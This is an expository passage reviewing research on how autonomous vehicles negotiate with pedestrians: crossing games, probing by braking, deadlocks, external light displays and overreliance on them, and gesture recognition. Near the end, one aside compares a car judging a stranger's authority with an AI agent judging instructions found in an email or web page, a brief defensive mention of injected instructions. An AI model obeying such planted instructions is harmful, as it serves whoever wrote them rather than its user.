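*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real AV, a small open-source vehicle that carries one passenger. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) presents this vehicle as a bridge between virtual reality and physical experiments with people. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of it. When the pedestrian and the vehicle were due to reach the same point at about the same time, the vehicle used Sequential Chicken, with a crash penalty of 100 seconds, to choose between full and half speed every half second.

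The study recorded 572 conflicts, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. This percentage is a poor guide to who would go first on a street, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing. The vehicle started closer to the meeting point after the pedestrian went first and farther away after the vehicle did. This produced more conflicts but also pushed the results towards an even split.

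The better evidence is how people's yielding changed as they approached the meeting point. Hardly anyone had yielded at four metres away, but nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, if the vehicle had not yielded first. With a crash penalty of 3 seconds, Sequential Chicken reproduced this curve well except in the last metre, where it predicted that people would yield about half the time and almost all of them did.

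Three seconds is far too low a figure for a real collision, and the experiment's safety rules probably explain much of this. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a fortieth of the speed of a robotaxi at 30 kilometres an hour. To match the vehicle's pace, participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. The passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go. Participants were told about the switch, and that they would count as "dead" and fail the crossing if the passenger had to step in. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

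Soni and Fox suggest that people may have wanted to avoid getting uncomfortably close to the vehicle, as well as to avoid a crash. That would explain why they yielded to something so slow.

This result is a weak guide to what an AV should do. The paper describes the study as the first real-world validation of the virtual-reality results, but a crash cost of 3 seconds matches the walking experiment much better. The fit also assumes that both sides use the same crash cost, although the vehicle used 100. In the one-round game, a car with a crash cost of 100 would press on 1% of the time, and a pedestrian with a cost of 3 seconds would yield only if that chance were above 33%. Participants who knew how the vehicle behaved should therefore hardly ever have given way. Since every participant faced a vehicle that played the game, the experiment can't show whether that vehicle made faster progress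 than one that always yielded.

### Should a car threaten pedestrians?

Suppose a robotaxi and the pedestrians it met all played the one-round game with a crash penalty of 100, and neither side could stop after choosing. They would crash on average once in 10,000 encounters. A car with 50 encounters a day would hit a pedestrian about every 200 days, a rate no city would accept.

A more realistic crash penalty makes the threat much smaller. Camara and colleagues suggest that people normally value avoiding a crash millions of times as much as saving a second of commuting. If *C* is a million, the car needs to press on only once in a million encounters, and both sides press on together once in a trillion. But no pedestrian could notice a threat that rare, and someone who has watched robotaxis stop 200 times will conclude that they always stop. To deter pedestrians, the car would have to refuse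 to yield often enough for them to see it, which means taking more risk than it would at equilibrium.

The law is another obstacle. Camara and Fox warn that if programmers deliberately made a car hit people occasionally, a court might treat a death as premeditated. They consider milder penalties, such as sounding a horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close to the person, which can be used more often and so could deter people without any collision. The legal status of these penalties is also unclear. They compare them with an experiment in which Facebook made some users sad without their consent, which drew wide criticism in 2014.

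Even a mild penalty would often affect the wrong people. It is meant to deter people who step out because they know the car will stop, but a small child, a blind person or someone looking at a phone may not notice the warning. Pedestrians who doubt that the car will stop already give way, and a car that sometimes doesn't stop confirms their doubt. If people hesitate because they can't judge what a car will do, as Markkula and colleagues' model suggests, making the car less predictable would reduce exploitation but increase hesitation.

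A car can take its turn in less troubling ways. Where it has priority, it can keep a steady speed while the person is still on the pavement and has plenty of time to stay there, and brake if they step out anyway. Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive in this way, which doesn't require programming them to hit anyone. This won't stop a determined prankster, but fines or fences might, also without building a chance of collision into the software.

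### Moving in order to learn

A car can also use its own movement to find out whether a pedestrian wants to cross. If it brakes visibly and she steps out, she wanted to cross, but if she stays where she is, she may not have wanted to. The car should update its estimate according to how likely each response is from someone who wants to cross and from someone who doesn't.

Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.67 that a waiting person wants to cross, close to the share in PIE among people who did not cross. It brakes, and the person still stands there. If that has a probability of 0.1 for someone who wants to cross and 0.9 for someone who does not, Bayes' rule gives

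(0.67 × 0.1) / (0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.9) = 0.18

The same rule shows what the car would learn from other combinations. All the probabilities are invented:

| Car | Person | Probability if they want to cross | Probability if they don't | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes visibly | Stays | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Brakes visibly | Steps out | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Keeps its speed | Stays | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

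Keeping its speed teaches the car almost nothing, because nearly everybody stays on the kerb in front of a car that isn't slowing.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, turned this into a planning method. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, which for two possibilities is 1 bit at a belief of 0.5 and zero when the car is certain. The car calculates how much each action would be expected to reduce entropy and weighs that against its ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions. In the example, entropy starts at 0.91 bits. Braking would lower it to an average of 0.44, while keeping speed would leave it almost unchanged. (A software agent can do something similar by asking its user a question.)

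Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on eight people in a driving simulator, who sometimes attended to the road and sometimes played a game on a phone. The car tried to tell whether they were paying attention by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. It identified their state more accurately than a car that only watched. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down for the inching car. When the driver was distracted, the car stopped and even backed up.

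That study involved drivers and a simulator, not a car inching towards a pedestrian. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept a car that probes them. They also assumed that the person's state stays fixed, though they recognised that probing might change it, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive. A later simulation study, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), made the same assumption. It does not hold for an undecided pedestrian, because the car's movement may determine what she decides. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related concern that an automated vehicle that talks to its own driver helps shape the behaviour it then observes, so what it can infer depends on how it prompted the response.

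Braking is the gentler probe, and it gives a hesitant person something she needs anyway. The belief of 0.18 depends heavily on assuming that only one in ten people who want to cross would stay put. If half of them would, because they don't yet trust the car, the belief falls only to 0.53. In the Leeds simulator, many people waited until the car had almost stopped, so a person who is still standing while the car brakes has revealed very little about whether she wants to cross.

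At a belief of 0.18 that the person wants to cross, the car would still have to wait longer, or start slowly enough to stop at once. With the probabilities in the table, 5% of people who want to cross and 1% of those who don't would step out in front of a car that kept going. The chance that this person steps out is then about 1.7%, which is still above the 1% threshold.

### When neither side moves

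In a *deadlock*, each side waits for the other to go. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driverless cars that learn in simulation to let another car go first when that gets everyone through faster. But yielding doesn't help when a pedestrian has already declined to go first.

*Cooperative Decision-Making in Shared Spaces* (Varga, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that pedestrians often walk quickly towards a road, slow down near it, and sometimes wait there although they could cross. A cautious AV will stop for them, and then nobody moves. The paper's interactive planner predicts the pedestrian's speed at each future step from the car's own planned movement, and it includes *intention lowering* to prevent deadlock.

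The car first estimates the pedestrian's intention to cross, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a camera to read gestures, posture and eye contact. When the pedestrian is near the road, it multiplies two settings by *I*:

new minimum distance = *I* × normal minimum distance

new weight on keeping away = *I* × normal weight

The less a person seems to want to cross, the closer the car may pass and the less it gains by keeping away. Varga and colleagues say that the car will cross carefully "after a certain time", but neither formula includes elapsed time, so continued waiting changes the settings only if the camera's estimate of the person's intent to cross falls.

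In 100 simulated runs, the planner scored −1.22 on a combined measure of safety, time and smoothness, where higher is better. A similar planner whose pedestrian forecast did not depend on the car's future movement scored −4.52, and a rule-based controller scored −16.50. These scores compare whole controllers, so they don't show how much intention lowering contributed.

The simulation also made recognising intention, the hardest part, easy. It gave pedestrians who intended to cross a random intention value between 0.5 and 1, and the others a value between 0 and 0.5. The car's estimate could be uncertain, but it never classed someone who wanted to cross as someone who did not. On PIE, by contrast, models trained to recognise intention did only slightly better than giving every pedestrian the same answer.

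A mistake would matter most for the woman who wants to cross but doubts the car. She stands still, leans back and looks uncertain, so a camera-based estimate of her intention to cross could easily be too low. With an estimate of 0.25, a minimum distance of 2 metres shrinks to 50 centimetres, and with an estimate of zero it disappears. The car would pass closest to someone who might still step forward. It would be safer to keep the minimum distance fixed and let the estimate affect only how long the car waits before creeping forward.

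## Do lights and displays on the car help people understand it?

A robotaxi that has stopped for a hesitant pedestrian could end the standoff by signaling that it will stay stopped. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, symbol, text, sound or projection that shows people outside a car what it is doing or will do. In most experiments, people trust a car with an eHMI more and feel safer in front of it, and they often cross sooner. They also tend to believe the eHMI when it is wrong. In one simulator study, more than a third of the participants were on the road when a car drove past with its yielding light on.

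### What the displays show

Designers have tried bands of light, words, pictograms, projections on the road, and screens with eyes that seem to look at the pedestrian. Lights are the most common. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 21 of 38 studies tested lights, 11 text and 10 icons. In a typical design, a band of light around the windscreen or the whole car slowly pulses cyan when the car is giving way. Green would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the pedestrian may go or that the car is about to move.

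According to Xiao and colleagues, people find text easier to understand than lights, and trust it more. But text takes longer to read than a flash takes to notice, is hard to make out from far away, and only helps people who know the language. A pulsing band of light doesn't depend on language, but people have to learn what it means, and it doesn't show who it is meant for.

The wording of a display also matters. "Braking" describes the car (an *allocentric* message), while "Walk" tells the pedestrian what to do (an *egocentric* message). An instruction leaves her less to work out, but "Walk" also suggests that the rest of the road is safe, and the car controls only its own movements. Instructions also raise concerns about liability. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, chose a display reading "ugokimasen",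 Japanese for "not moving", partly because they did not want the car to give pedestrians orders.

Waymo's robotaxis already have a display on the dome that houses their roof sensors. It can show a rider's initials, to help them find the right car, and a pedestrian symbol when the car is giving way to someone on foot. In 2019 the engineering body SAE International recommended a turquoise lamp to show that an automated system is driving, and in 2023 Mercedes-Benz received permission to use turquoise lights in California and Nevada. Such a lamp doesn't show whether the car will yield. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) cites research in which pedestrians were dissatisfied with a light that showed only that the car was automated, and preferred one that also showed the car's intention.

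British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code does not accept this use (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024, *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*). An AV that copied them would be easy to understand but would go against the code.

### Do people cross sooner?

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested the same light band on pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In virtual reality, forty people each walked across a two-lane road, cycled past a junction where automated cars were turning across their path, and drove up to a crossroads where the priority rules left each of three vehicles waiting for another. In every scenario an automated car gave way, sometimes with the light band and sometimes without, and nobody explained what the light meant.

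| | No display | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The ratings combine all three roles, but the light's effect on behaviour varied by role. With the light, drivers got out of the deadlock a little sooner, cyclists took longer, and pedestrians did not step out significantly earlier. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design could serve everyone, which would make a common standard easier to agree on. The ratings support that conclusion better than the timings do. The light never came on for a car that failed to yield, so the study could not show whether people would also trust a false signal.

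Other experiments do find that people cross earlier when the car has a light display. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, used the Leeds pedestrian simulator. A car came round a corner at 48 kilometres an hour and either kept going or braked to a stop 3 metres short of the participant. In three quarters of the trials in which it yielded, a bright white band around the car also began to pulse. People stepped out earlier with the light than without it, and earlier still when it came on one second before the car began to brake rather than one second after.

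Liu and colleagues compared a display with a human driver's gesture, using a real car in an underground car park. The actual driver sat hidden behind mirror film. In some trials a dummy driver sat at a false steering wheel and waved people across, and in others the seat was visibly empty. Each of the 32 participants met the car 20 times. After each crossing, they rated how easy its intention had been to understand:

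| | "Strongly agree" that the intention was easy to understand |
|---|---|
| Driver who waves | 59% |
| Empty seat, no display | 23% |
| Empty seat, "not moving" display | 54% |

By this measure, the display made up for most of what people lost when the driver's seat was empty. People also reported hesitating more with the empty seat, and less once the car had a display. The car never exceeded 8 kilometres an hour. Everyone met the conditions in the order shown, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

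Not every study finds a benefit. Lau and colleagues mention a field study by Clamann and colleagues in which a display made no difference to people's willingness to cross, although the participants said it would be useful.

### Is braking enough?

The main objection to external lights and displays (eHMIs) is that pedestrians already judge what a car will do from how it moves, and drivers rarely honk or flash their lights. If a robotaxi brakes early and visibly, a light may add little.

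Several experiments support this. In two described by Lau and colleagues, people started to cross significantly earlier when an automated car braked more defensively, and noticed harder braking sooner. In a third, with a real car, Dey and colleagues found that when the light contradicted the car's movement, people's willingness to cross depended mainly on the movement. They recommended combining a light with gentle braking, at 2.4 metres per second squared, that starts 45 metres from the pedestrian and ends 5 metres short of them. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would stop this way if its driver had noticed someone early.

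Xiao and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with 40 students, who watched videos of a car with animated headlights. The lights affected their decisions mainly when the car kept a constant speed or was farther away. When it slowed down, its braking mattered more. (The same paper gives contradictory accounts of how people read the lights. Its list of main findings states that faster animation deterred people from crossing, while its abstract links faster animation to more crossing.)

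In an online study of 149 people, Lau and colleagues varied the braking and the light separately. Videos showed a car or a city bus approaching at 30 kilometres an hour and either slowing almost to a stop or keeping its speed. The vehicle had no light, a steady light or a pulsing light that signalled yielding. The pulsing light made people feel safer both when the vehicle yielded and when it kept its speed and the signal was false, so movement did not simply override the light. However, the study measured people's feelings rather than their crossing behaviour, because each video ended with the vehicle still 11 metres away and nobody had to step out.

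Braking shows that a car is stopping, but once it has stopped, nothing in its movement shows how long it will stay, which a hesitant pedestrian may want to know. The family in the YouTube clip had no way to tell that the stopped car was about to move off. Liu and colleagues designed their display for this moment. It showed "Not moving" only once the car had stopped, and the message blinked twice before the car drove on. A light may therefore be most useful to a person who doubts the car after it has stopped, although most experiments test lights while the car is approaching.

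### When the light comes on and the car does not stop

Kaleefathullah and colleagues also tested what happens when the signal is false. They recruited 60 people for 50 crossings each, and left out seven who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. By the end of the 36th crossing, the remaining 53 had seen the light 18 times in the main trials, and the car had stopped every time. On the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached them 2.8 seconds later.

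Nineteen of the 53 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Some had walked far enough for the virtual car to hit them, while others had stepped out, noticed that it wasn't slowing and moved back. In the earlier trials, where the car also kept its speed but had no light, people from the same group were on the road in only 4 of 636 cases (0.6%). They could evidently tell when a car wasn't stopping, but with the light on, many of them didn't check in time.

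This is *overreliance*, which means acting on a machine's signal without checking it against other evidence. The participants had some excuse, since the consent form stated that the light meant the car was yielding. But their own experience was thin support for stepping out on the light alone. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the chance of a false signal after *n* true ones at

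1/(*n* + 2)

After 18 true signals, that is 5%. At the 1-to-99 costs from the yielding example, a pedestrian who goes by the light alone should walk only when the chance of a false signal is below 1%. She would need about 100 true signals to be that confident. (An AI agent's user who approves its stated plan without checking what it does is taking the same kind of risk.)

Checking the car's movement takes less time. After braking for one second at the gentler of the two rates in the experiment, the car would have slowed from 48 to 40 kilometres an hour. But if the light comes on a second before the brakes, pedestrians can't tell a true signal from a false one during that second. The early light gets people across sooner partly because it prompts them to move before they can check whether the car is braking.

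Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected people who were used to the early light to make the mistake more often, but the two groups hardly differed (10 of 28 and 9 of 25). All the participants were students or university staff aged 18 to 35, and the simulator had no sound. A real car might also have braked in an emergency. We can't predict from this study how many people would be hit on a street, but it does show that a light can mislead people about something they otherwise judge well.

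### When the signal is meant for someone else

A car that is working properly can also mislead a pedestrian if it slows down, with its yielding light on, for someone else or for a queue ahead. Lee and colleagues recreated this in virtual reality. Two cars approached at 48 kilometres an hour, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. In 80% of trials, the second car stopped for the participant. In the rest, it slowed down for a red light 34 metres past the crossing point and drove through the place where the participant would cross. The second car had either no display, a pulsing cyan band, or flashing headlights. The displays came on whenever it braked, whether for the participant or for the red light.

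It is hard to tell whether the car is braking for the pedestrian or for the traffic light. In both cases, it began braking when it was 40 metres away. Two seconds later, it was doing 31 kilometres an hour if it was stopping for the pedestrian and 37 if it was stopping for the light.

When the car was slowing for the traffic light, people crossed in 57% of trials with no display, 54% with the light band and 57% with flashing headlights. Most of these crossings were probably safe, because the car took 3.8 seconds to reach the crossing point and a pedestrian needs about 3 seconds to cross a 4.2-metre lane at an ordinary walking pace. Most of those who crossed set off at once, while the car was still at least 39 metres away. They could have judged the gap long enough without expecting the car to stop.

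The display made a difference to people who set off later:

| | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away, car yielding | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away, car slowing for the traffic light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell the two cases apart. At these distances, they were about twice as likely to cross when the car was stopping for them as when it was slowing for the traffic light. But flashing headlights encouraged them to cross in both cases. Of the 14 collisions, 11 happened with flashing headlights, which is about 6% of the trials in which the car was slowing for the traffic light. Only five of the 29 people in the analysis had any collisions, so the rate depends heavily on a few of them.

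The headlights were probably more dangerous than the cyan band because people already knew what headlights meant. Nobody had explained the band, and it had little effect. If designers choose a signal that people understand at once, people will also follow it when it is meant for somebody else.

On a wider road, the misleading signal can come from a car in another lane. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross two lanes of automated cars in virtual reality while a headset tracked where they looked. In each trial, only the cars in one lane yielded. The cars either had no display or had one that showed a description ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

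Pedestrians crossed sooner when only the cars in the near lane had displays, but later when the cars in both lanes had them. With no displays, they waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. The average fell to 8.9 seconds when the cars in the near lane displayed what they were doing, and to 7.6 seconds when they displayed instructions. With displays in both lanes, it rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. People seem to have had more to work out when there were two messages, so benefits measured with a single car may not carry over to a street with many cars.

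Ye and colleagues counted someone as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the cars that were not yielding and waiting for them. The results depended on which car was yielding and what the other one displayed:

| | Yielding car shows "Braking" | Yielding car shows "Walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding car in the far lane, near car has no display | 11% | 53% |
| Yielding car in the far lane, near car shows "Driving" | 7% | 9% |
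| Yielding car in the far lane, near car shows "Stop" | 11% | 47% |
| Yielding car in the near lane, far car has no display | 16% | 42% |
| Yielding car in the near lane, far car shows "Driving" | 29% | 4% |
| Yielding car in the near lane, far car shows "Stop" | 31% | 4% |

The top row shows the clearest danger. A car in the far lane displays "Walk", and about half the participants pay too little attention to the nearer car, which will reach them first. "Braking" misled far fewer people there, presumably because it describes only one car. (For the 47% in the third row, the paper's text gives a different display on the near car, but its table and statistical model support the version here.)

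The last two rows show the opposite, so "Braking" isn't always the safer message. Ye and colleagues' participants also rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than descriptions, so a company that chooses a display by customer surveys could easily pick "Walk".

People left themselves less room when the cars had displays, though being misled in this sense is not the same as being hit. In the near lane, the average time between a person getting clear and the next car arriving was 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with them. Most participants worked in transport or researched it, and all were in their twenties, so other pedestrians might do better or worse.

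### Trust after a failure

People's trust ratings recover quickly after one false signal. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 on the crossing where the light failed, and rose again as soon as the light worked. But people who were used to the early light still trusted the car less over the next 12 crossings than over the 12 before the failure, and both groups stepped out later than before.

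When the light failed again on the 50th crossing, 5 of the 53 people were on the road, down from 19. All five were among the 25 people whose light normally came on after the car had begun to brake, and none were among the 28 whose light came on earlier. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early light gave people time to wait and see whether the car slowed, while people with the late light had to act quickly to benefit from it. This explanation needs another test, because they thought of it after seeing the result and it rests on five people. If it holds, an early light is riskier than a late one until people learn to check it against the car's movement, and safer after that.

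Lee and colleagues' participants also learned as the trials went on. Thirteen of the 14 collisions came in the first two of the three blocks. Over time, people facing flashing headlights tended to wait longer when the car was yielding, as if checking that it really was slowing down. Drivers may learn to do the same on ordinary roads. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which Malaysian drivers, who often see unreliable turn signals, relied more on another car's movement to judge what it would do, while British drivers relied heavily on the signal.

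Trust also falls after repeated failures. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022), 36 people watched videos of a car with a light display in a parking area. Their ratings of the display rose while its signals matched the car's movements, and fell significantly after several signals that didn't. The 17 participants aged 65 or over rated it more highly than the younger ones at every stage, including after the malfunctions. The study measured opinions, not crossings, but if older people also act on that trust, false signals would put them at greater risk, and a collision is more likely to injure them severely.

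### What instruction changes

Learning from failures is dangerous on a real street, so Liu and colleagues tried explaining the display instead. Before the last five crossings, they gave each participant a document and a demonstration covering when "not moving" would appear, what the two blinks meant and when the car would leave. They point out that without an explanation, somebody might take "not moving" to mean that the car had broken down.

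After the instruction, people found the car easier to understand and predict, and they reported about as little hesitation as they had with the driver who waved. This condition always came last, after 15 other crossings, so the study can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of practice.

Teaching people what a light means can also make them rely on it too much. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had told their participants what the light meant, and a third of them relied on it and walked into the road. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which explaining an unfamiliar light led people to trust it too much. The explanation would have to include the signal's limits. Kaleefathullah and colleagues propose teaching pedestrians that a car's light may be meant for another person, or for a crossing farther down the road. They did not test whether such a warning works, and a city has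 no practical way to give it to every child and visitor.

### Showing the message only when it is needed

If every car displays a message at every encounter, people have more signals to read, including more that are meant for someone else. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that comes on only when the pedestrian and the car seem to have conflicting plans about who should go first.

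The software starts from the acceleration that the pedestrian would need to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the car:

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*)/*T*²

Here *d* is her distance from that point, *v* is her speed and *T* is the number of seconds until the car gets there. Suppose the car is 4 seconds away and she is 2 metres from the point. If she is walking at 1.4 metres per second, *a* is −0.45. She would have to slow down to meet the car, so she is on course to go first. If she is standing still, *a* is +0.25, which is a sign that she will let the car go first.

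Sun and colleagues used 275 recorded encounters between pedestrians and human drivers to learn where the boundary between going first and yielding lies. They did the same for the car. The software then turns each party's position relative to its boundary into a score between 0 and 1, *s*ₚ for the pedestrian and *s*ᵥ for the car, and combines them:

agreement = *s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The car and the pedestrian agree when one is going and the other is yielding. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, give an agreement of about 0.9, while two scores of 0.1 give only 0.18. The display turns on when agreement is below 0.9 and both seem to be yielding or both seem to be going. It shows "WALK" if the car is yielding and "DON'T WALK" if it is not.

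Thirty-two people tried this in virtual reality. Sun and colleagues compared it with no display and with one that always came on 25 metres away. They also measured hesitation directly, as the time a person spent slowing down or nearly stationary before crossing without further pauses. When the car yielded, the averages were:

| | No display | "WALK" from 25 m | "WALK" on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
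| Hesitation | 5.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Time from first look to crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Attention to surroundings (self-rated, 0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Both displays shortened hesitation. The adaptive version shortened it by a further 0.8 seconds, but this difference is small compared with the differences between people and could be due to chance. The adaptive display came on in every one of these trials, so any advantage here can only have come from better timing. When the car did not yield, the adaptive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, and people began to stop after 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for each of the other versions.

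Tying the display to the pedestrian's behaviour seems promising when someone wants to cross but doubts the car, because it responds to the standoff. But the software infers intention from position and speed alone. A person waiting for a friend 2 metres from the crossing point produces the same numbers as the woman with one foot in the road, so the car would show "WALK" to both. The experiment could not reveal this because Sun and colleagues had asked everyone to cross as quickly as possible.

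The wording makes the error worse. "WALK" is wrong for the person waiting for a friend, and possibly dangerous for anyone else who reads it while another car is coming in the next lane. "Stopped" would be true for all of them. If the car then stayed where it was, the woman at the crosswalk would also learn the one thing she couldn't see from its braking.

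## Can a driverless car follow a wave or a police officer's hand?

Cars can signal to pedestrians with lights and displays, but people also signal to cars. The parents in the YouTube clip waved a driverless car on, but it stopped beside them. If the software had recognized the wave as a signal to go and acted on it, the family could have crossed behind the car.

Where traffic lights have failed, a police officer may also direct traffic by hand, holding back one line of cars with a raised palm and waving another through. A driverless car has to recognise the gesture, judge whether the person has the authority to direct it, and decide what to do if the instruction contradicts a light or a sign. Researchers have mostly tested recognition, but in the collision that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026, the car had interpreted the officer's signal correctly and still made a mistake.

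### Why a gesture is harder to read than a path

Even a crude forecast of a pedestrian's path over the next half second is seldom far off, because someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only about 70 centimetres in that time. The meaning of a gesture has no such physical limit. A raised palm can mean "stop", "thank you" or, with a small sweep to the side, "go round me", and a car that picks the wrong meaning may do the opposite of what the pedestrian wants.

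A gesture's meaning also depends on its timing and on who it is for. If a pedestrian raises her palm as she steps off the kerb, she is probably asking the car to wait. If she does it after the car has stopped, she is probably saying thank you. If she is facing a friend across the road, the gesture has nothing to do with the car.

Training data are also a problem. A model can learn to predict pedestrians' paths from recordings alone, because the footage shows where each person went. To learn what a wave meant, it also needs someone to watch the clip and give an opinion. Recordings contain few waves, since pedestrians and drivers settle most encounters through movement.

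Hands also look small to a camera. At a distance of 30 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers about 35 metres of street. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, a standing adult at that distance is about 95 pixels tall, and an open hand is only 5 or 6 pixels across. Robotaxis can use sharper cameras, but the hand is still a small part of the image.

### What a vision-language model missed

Tran, Yu and colleagues used a vision-language model to investigate why machines misread gestures in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025). Only 23 of the 346 clips in the JAAD dataset were labelled as showing an explicit gesture towards the car. They used all 23, along with 23 random clips in which a pedestrian only looked at the car and 23 in which no pedestrian looked or gestured at it.

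Tran and colleagues call the model GPT-4V, but the version they ran, in January 2025, was GPT-4o. They gave it each clip as a series of still images, and it output 1 for a clear gesture towards the car, 0 for none, and 0.5 for uncertain cases. They worded the question three ways and took the majority answer.

The model was clearly right on 2 of the 23 clips with gestures and on 20 of the other 46. Most of its remaining answers on those 46 were "unsure" rather than wrong. Distance doesn't explain the failures, because the people in the clips that Tran and colleagues reviewed were within about 10 metres of the car.

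Most of the missed gestures were small and quick. In 16 of the 21 clips, people did things like raising a hand at waist or chest height, waving while holding a shopping bag, or nodding briefly. The other five are more worrying, because they included a hand raised above the shoulder, a nod that was almost a bow, and open palms with the fingers spread. (The labels may be wrong in places. In one clip, the researcher who reviewed the footage could not find the nod even after watching it repeatedly.)

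The model's explanations help show what it relied on. For all 21 missed or uncertain gestures, its explanation was that there was no hand movement directed at the car. In 24 of the 26 problem clips without a gesture, it inferred some interaction from other cues, such as a person standing close to the car, facing it or walking across its path. In four, it treated an unrelated arm movement as a possible signal. Pedestrians in such clips were, for example, holding a phone or adjusting a hat.

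Context could also have the opposite effect. At marked crosswalks, the model sometimes inferred that pedestrians didn't need to gesture, which could lead it to miss a nod of thanks. Its output often mentioned rain, glare and shadows, but the manual review found no external condition consistently associated with the errors.

These explanations can suggest what caused an error, but they don't record the cause. Tran and colleagues warn that such a model can describe things that aren't in the picture. Its explanations also didn't always match its answers. In many cases, the explanation was that there was no hand gesture, but the answer was still "unsure".

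Tran and colleagues suggest that large, sustained gestures work better, and that it helps to face the car or pause before crossing. This is reasonable advice for a pedestrian who knows what she wants, but a hesitant one is more likely to half-raise her hand, and her pause could mean several things. Tran and colleagues also caution against relying too much on standard gestures, and recommend systems that use more context and can express uncertainty.

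Other models of the time had similar trouble. According to Tran and colleagues, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, which can run on a small computer without an internet connection, as a model in a car might need to. The models could interpret some traffic gestures without special training, but not accurately or consistently enough to be reliable.

Developers have released much stronger models since then. Takken and You tested newer models, but on predicting crossings rather than reading gestures. Models have probably become better at reading gestures too, though the 2025 results can't show by how much. Running current models on the same 69 clips would be an easy way to find out. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can follow orders, because the test covered only whether someone was gesturing at the car, not what the gesture meant.

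### Who may give the order

Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to follow an officer's instructions instead of the posted rules. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A uniform, a patrol car with its lights on and a position in the middle of the junction are evidence of authority. But a road worker without a police uniform may have a good reason to direct traffic, and a prankster can buy a reflective vest.

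How sure the car needs to be depends on the order. With the same costs as before, 1 for a needless stop and 99 for a dangerous mistake, the car should obey a "stop" signal if there is more than a 1% chance that it is genuine, so it hardly matters who is giving it. If someone waves the car through a red light, the costs are reversed. Going is the better choice only if

*p* > 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99

Here *p* is the chance that the gesture means "go", is meant for this car, and comes from someone with the authority to give it. If the three judgements are independent and the car is 95% sure of each, *p* is only 0.86. For *p* to reach 0.99, the car would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

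The car can lower that threshold by checking for cross traffic. If it can see that every other vehicle has stopped, driving through the red light by mistake is much less dangerous. If the harm of that mistake is rated 9 instead of 99, the threshold falls to 0.9. A careful human driver does roughly the same thing when a stranger starts directing traffic during a power cut.

Obeying every "stop" has a drawback of its own. Anyone could hold up a robotaxi by raising a hand, much as people in La Rochelle and Trikala stepped in front of the automated minibuses, and a passenger alone at night might find that frightening. A car could stop for anyone at first and require better evidence of authority before it agrees to stay. (An AI agent that finds an instruction in an email or on a web page also has to judge whether the writer may give it orders.)

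### When the officer disappears from view

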